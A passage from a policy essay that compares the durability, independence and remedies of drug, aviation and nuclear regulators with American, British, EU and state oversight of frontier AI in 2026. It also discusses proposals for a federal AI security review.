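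The ruling matters less than it may seem. A president could already replace the heads of the FDA and the FAA at will, and the FDA became a powerful regulator anyway. Trump removed an NRC commissioner in 2025 despite the commission's protection. The ruling also lets a president who wants stricter reviews dismiss a commissioner who obstructs them. But companies lose some predictability. Holland & Knight (2026), a law firm, wrote that businesses had relied on the priorities of independent agencies staying fairly stable whichever party held the White House.

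The Court left open how far its reasoning extends to lower-ranking officials and ordinary civil servants. This question may matter more for safety, because they do most of the reviewing.

### Expertise and reputation

Frances Kelsey, who held up approval of thalidomide at the FDA, had trained in medicine and pharmacology and kept asking the distributor for better evidence that the drug was safe. An agency without staff with that training would have had to rely on the company's account of its product, as the FAA relied on Boeing's account of the 737 MAX's flight software.

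Expertise also protects the agency itself, as Carpenter argued in his history of the FDA, *Reputation and Power*. In the Harvard Gazette's *Peering into gearworks of FDA* (2010), he said that much of the agency's power comes from how its various audiences see it. When newspapers reported what Kelsey had prevented, she became a national hero, and attacking the FDA as useless became risky for politicians.

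*Drug Kingpin*, an *Issues in Science and Technology* review of the book, describes the four parts of an agency's reputation that Carpenter distinguished. People judge whether the agency makes the right decisions, whether it has the knowledge to do so, whether it follows proper procedures, and whether it cares about the people its decisions affect and resists improper influence. An agency can do well on one and badly on another. The FDA's approval of Aduhelm, against the advice of its outside experts, probably damaged all four.

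A good reputation can also weaken oversight, because legislators who trust an agency may stop checking it. The FAA's standing as the world's leading aviation regulator may have helped hide how much it had come to rely on Boeing.

### An independent accident investigator

If a regulator investigates an accident involving something it approved, it has to judge its own work. In the 1970s, Congress avoided this problem in transport by separating the National Transportation Safety Board from the Transportation Department. The board investigates accidents and publishes recommendations, but it can't make rules, so it has no approvals of its own to defend.

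In the dispute over child seats on aircraft, for example, the FAA was probably right to reject the board's advice, but it had to argue its case in public, with figures that outsiders could check.

*Slaughter* may also affect such bodies. According to the National Law Review, the Court left some room for entities that investigate or gather information for Congress, but that room seems narrow. The dissenting justices named the Chemical Safety Board, which investigates industrial accidents, among the agencies at risk.

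### Foreign regulators that can refuse

A company that exports its products needs foreign regulators to trust its home regulator. When foreign regulators lost trust in the FAA over the 737 MAX, it cost Boeing a lot of money. Exporters therefore have a reason to want a credible regulator at home, even if they complain about its delays.

This check works less well for AI. A country can stop a foreign company from selling a model to its citizens, but it can't stop a criminal abroad from using that model against them. Carpenter and Ezell therefore think that common international rules matter much more for AI than for drugs. They also think identical rules would have a drawback, because regulators learn from one another's different approaches.

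### Remedies short of a shutdown

A regulator whose only remedy is drastic is likely to use it too late or too readily. The FDA, which lacked the power to order a new label, was slow to act on Vioxx, and the NRC hesitated to close Davis-Besse. In June 2026, the American government used a drastic remedy too readily with Anthropic's models.

Suppose a product will cause $1 billion of harm if a suspected fault is real. Shutting it down would cost $100 million and prevent all of the harm, while restricting its riskiest use would cost $5 million and prevent 80 percent. If *p* is the chance that the fault is real, the expected costs in millions of dollars are:

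do nothing = 1,000 × *p*

restrict = 5 + 200 × *p*

shut down = 100

A regulator that can only shut the product down should do nothing until *p* reaches 10 percent. If it can also restrict the product, it should do so from about 0.6 percent and shut the product down only above 47.5 percent. Without the option to restrict, the regulator leaves the public exposed at 5 percent, and at 20 percent it imposes a $100 million shutdown when a restriction would have been better.

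The FAA's cap on MAX production after the door plug blowout put pressure on Boeing while airlines kept flying the aircraft that had passed inspection.

### The case for expiry dates

Durability is only good if the review is good. Carpenter and Ezell argue that governments should treat any existing policy as partly an experiment and adapt it as they learn. This is especially important for AI. They note that critics have found the American and European definitions of powerful models both too broad and too narrow. If a legislature fixed such a definition permanently, the review might soon cover the wrong models. The combined license for reactors was too rigid in a similar way, as Vogtle's builders found.

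An expiry date forces legislators to look at the evidence again. Congress used the 2007 renewal of the drug fees to strengthen the FDA's powers over drugs already on sale.

But a review with an expiry date can also end because legislators fail to act. If a review expires every five years and has a 90 percent chance of renewal each time, its chance of surviving four renewals is 0.9⁴, or about 66 percent. About a third of such reviews would therefore be gone after 20 years, whereas Patashnik said that about 15 percent of government programs end within that time.

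Patashnik advised putting short expiry dates on programs whose beneficiaries will fight for renewal, and making the others as permanent as possible, or at least having them last a decade. Drug fees suit a short period because the drug companies want them. A duty to test AI models would mostly protect people who never learn that it helped them, so it needs a longer period. Legislators could make the duty permanent, let the thresholds and test methods expire every two or three years, and require an outside body to report regularly on whether the duty is still worthwhile.

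### How AI oversight scores in late 2026

By these standards, the American federal program is weak. The stronger arrangements elsewhere each have only some of the features.

| Condition | American federal testing | Stronger example elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| Basis in statute | No, an executive order | EU AI Act and California's SB 53 |
| Secure funding | No, and the budget is small | UK AI Security Institute has a larger budget |
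| Protection from dismissal | No | California's attorney general, whom voters elect |
| In-house expertise | Some, but people have left | UK AI Security Institute |
| Independent accident investigator | No | None |
| Foreign regulators that can refuse | Partly, through the EU | None much stronger |
| Remedies short of a shutdown | No formal ones | EU AI Act |

Trump created the voluntary testing window by order in June 2026, so he or a successor can end it as easily as he ended Biden's rule. Testing depends largely on a small unit of the Commerce Department, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), which receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget (Associated Press, *Staff at the US center for AI safety*, ABC News, 2026). In 2008 the FDA spent 68 times CAISSI's budget on reviewing new drugs, though it had far more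 products to review.

In April 2026 the government hired a director for CAISSI and fired him within days. His replacement resigned after a few months, and the head of CAISSI's parent institute has been filling in. The center has stopped publishing its reports on how safely AI systems perform, and Congress began asking why in August. Without these reports, outsiders can't judge whether CAISSI gets its decisions right, so the center can hardly earn the kind of reputation that protects the FDA.

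Two former officials told the Associated Press anonymously that CAISSI officials now answer informally to a White House office. In October, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report by The Information that the administration planned to move three senior CAISSI officials there. They would report to Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. A White House official attributed the planned move to coordination problems with the Commerce Department.

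Critics worry that the White House might alter or bury findings that embarrass the technology industry. Others argue that CAISSI could gain influence and money by being closer to the president. Both could happen, since officials who decide AI policy would hear about a dangerous model sooner but could also suppress the news more easily. Publishing the results would reduce the risk of suppression, though CAISSI would have to leave out details that could help attackers.

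The UK government set up its AI Security Institute in 2023 without giving it its own statute, and developers provide their models voluntarily. The institute has money and expertise but can't stop a model's release. Carpenter and Ezell note that the United States, Japan and Canada later set up similar institutes, so a body without legal powers can still influence other governments.

The EU AI Act is almost the reverse, with strong legal powers and unfinished standards. It lets the European Commission, among other things, fine developers of general-purpose models, demand that they reduce a risk, and restrict sales of their models. The EU's delay covered high-risk uses, not these models. Because American developers want European customers, the Commission could in principle act as the foreign regulator that refuses to defer, but it might hesitate to take such a serious step against a major American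 company.

American states have put the most AI oversight into law. Jenner & Block's *California Continues to Lead on AI with New Legislation and Enforcement Steps* calls SB 53 the country's first law regulating frontier developers. It lets the attorney general seek fines but doesn't require anyone to approve a model before release. *The campaign to stop federal AI laws is backfiring*, from Transformer, a weekly AI policy newsletter, discusses SB 315, a bill that passed in Illinois in 2026 after opponents had spent a year blocking federal rules. State laws are also vulnerable. *Artificial Intelligence legislative efforts increase across the US* (Djuric, 2026) reports that Colorado passed a broad AI act in 2024 and had revised key parts of it by June 2026. Patashnik's research would lead us to expect such revisions in a law's first years.

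### Proposals for a federal review

Martijn Rasser made the most complete proposal for an American review in the defense publication War on the Rocks, a few weeks after the shutdown of Anthropic's models. *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* (Rasser, 2026) called on Congress to create a permanent agency for AI security reviews, with adequate funding, safeguards against capture, and its own emergency powers with proportionate remedies. Rasser also wanted allied countries to eventually recognize one another's reviews.

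Rasser expected critics to object that industry would capture such an agency or that politicians would misuse it. He replied that both problems already existed. Amazon's researchers had reportedly found a way around the safeguards on Anthropic's models, and Amazon's chief executive told the Treasury secretary. The shutdown order followed within about a day, and it remains unclear whether anyone independent had checked the finding. Anthropic had also been in a public quarrel with the Pentagon since March, so an observer could reasonably suspect a personal motive, though Rasser did not rely on that suspicion. He argued that even a valid security concern should go through a fixed procedure instead of being decided by one company's word against another's.

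The argument is persuasive about procedure but weaker about independence. After *Slaughter*, Congress probably can't protect the agency's leaders from dismissal, so the agency would need other safeguards. Congress could require it to publish its reasons, let companies appeal to a court, protect its staff and fund it for several years at a time. A president could still replace the agency's head, but would find it harder to change a verdict unnoticed.

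Anthropic has also circulated a proposal in Congress. Politico published the confidential draft bill in October 2026, and The Next Web described the reaction in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*. Under the bill, outside evaluators would not need a license, and the government could block a model only by convincing a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. This would put the burden of proof on the regulator, as in the beryllium dispute, and a court might not accept evidence of a danger that nobody has yet seen. But a judge would have to hear the government's case, and Anthropic got no such hearing in June.

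The draft would also override some state laws, though Anthropic said the wording was "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite it. The following month, Amodei proposed mandatory tests that would be stricter than the leaked draft.

A bipartisan group in Congress released a discussion draft called the Great American AI Act on June 4, 2026. Djuric reports that it covers frontier AI governance as well as the workforce, cybersecurity and research, but nobody had formally introduced it by the end of June. Support from both parties would make a law less likely to be repealed, so the draft's sponsors may make it more durable by keeping that support than by adding stricter provisions that only one party will vote for.
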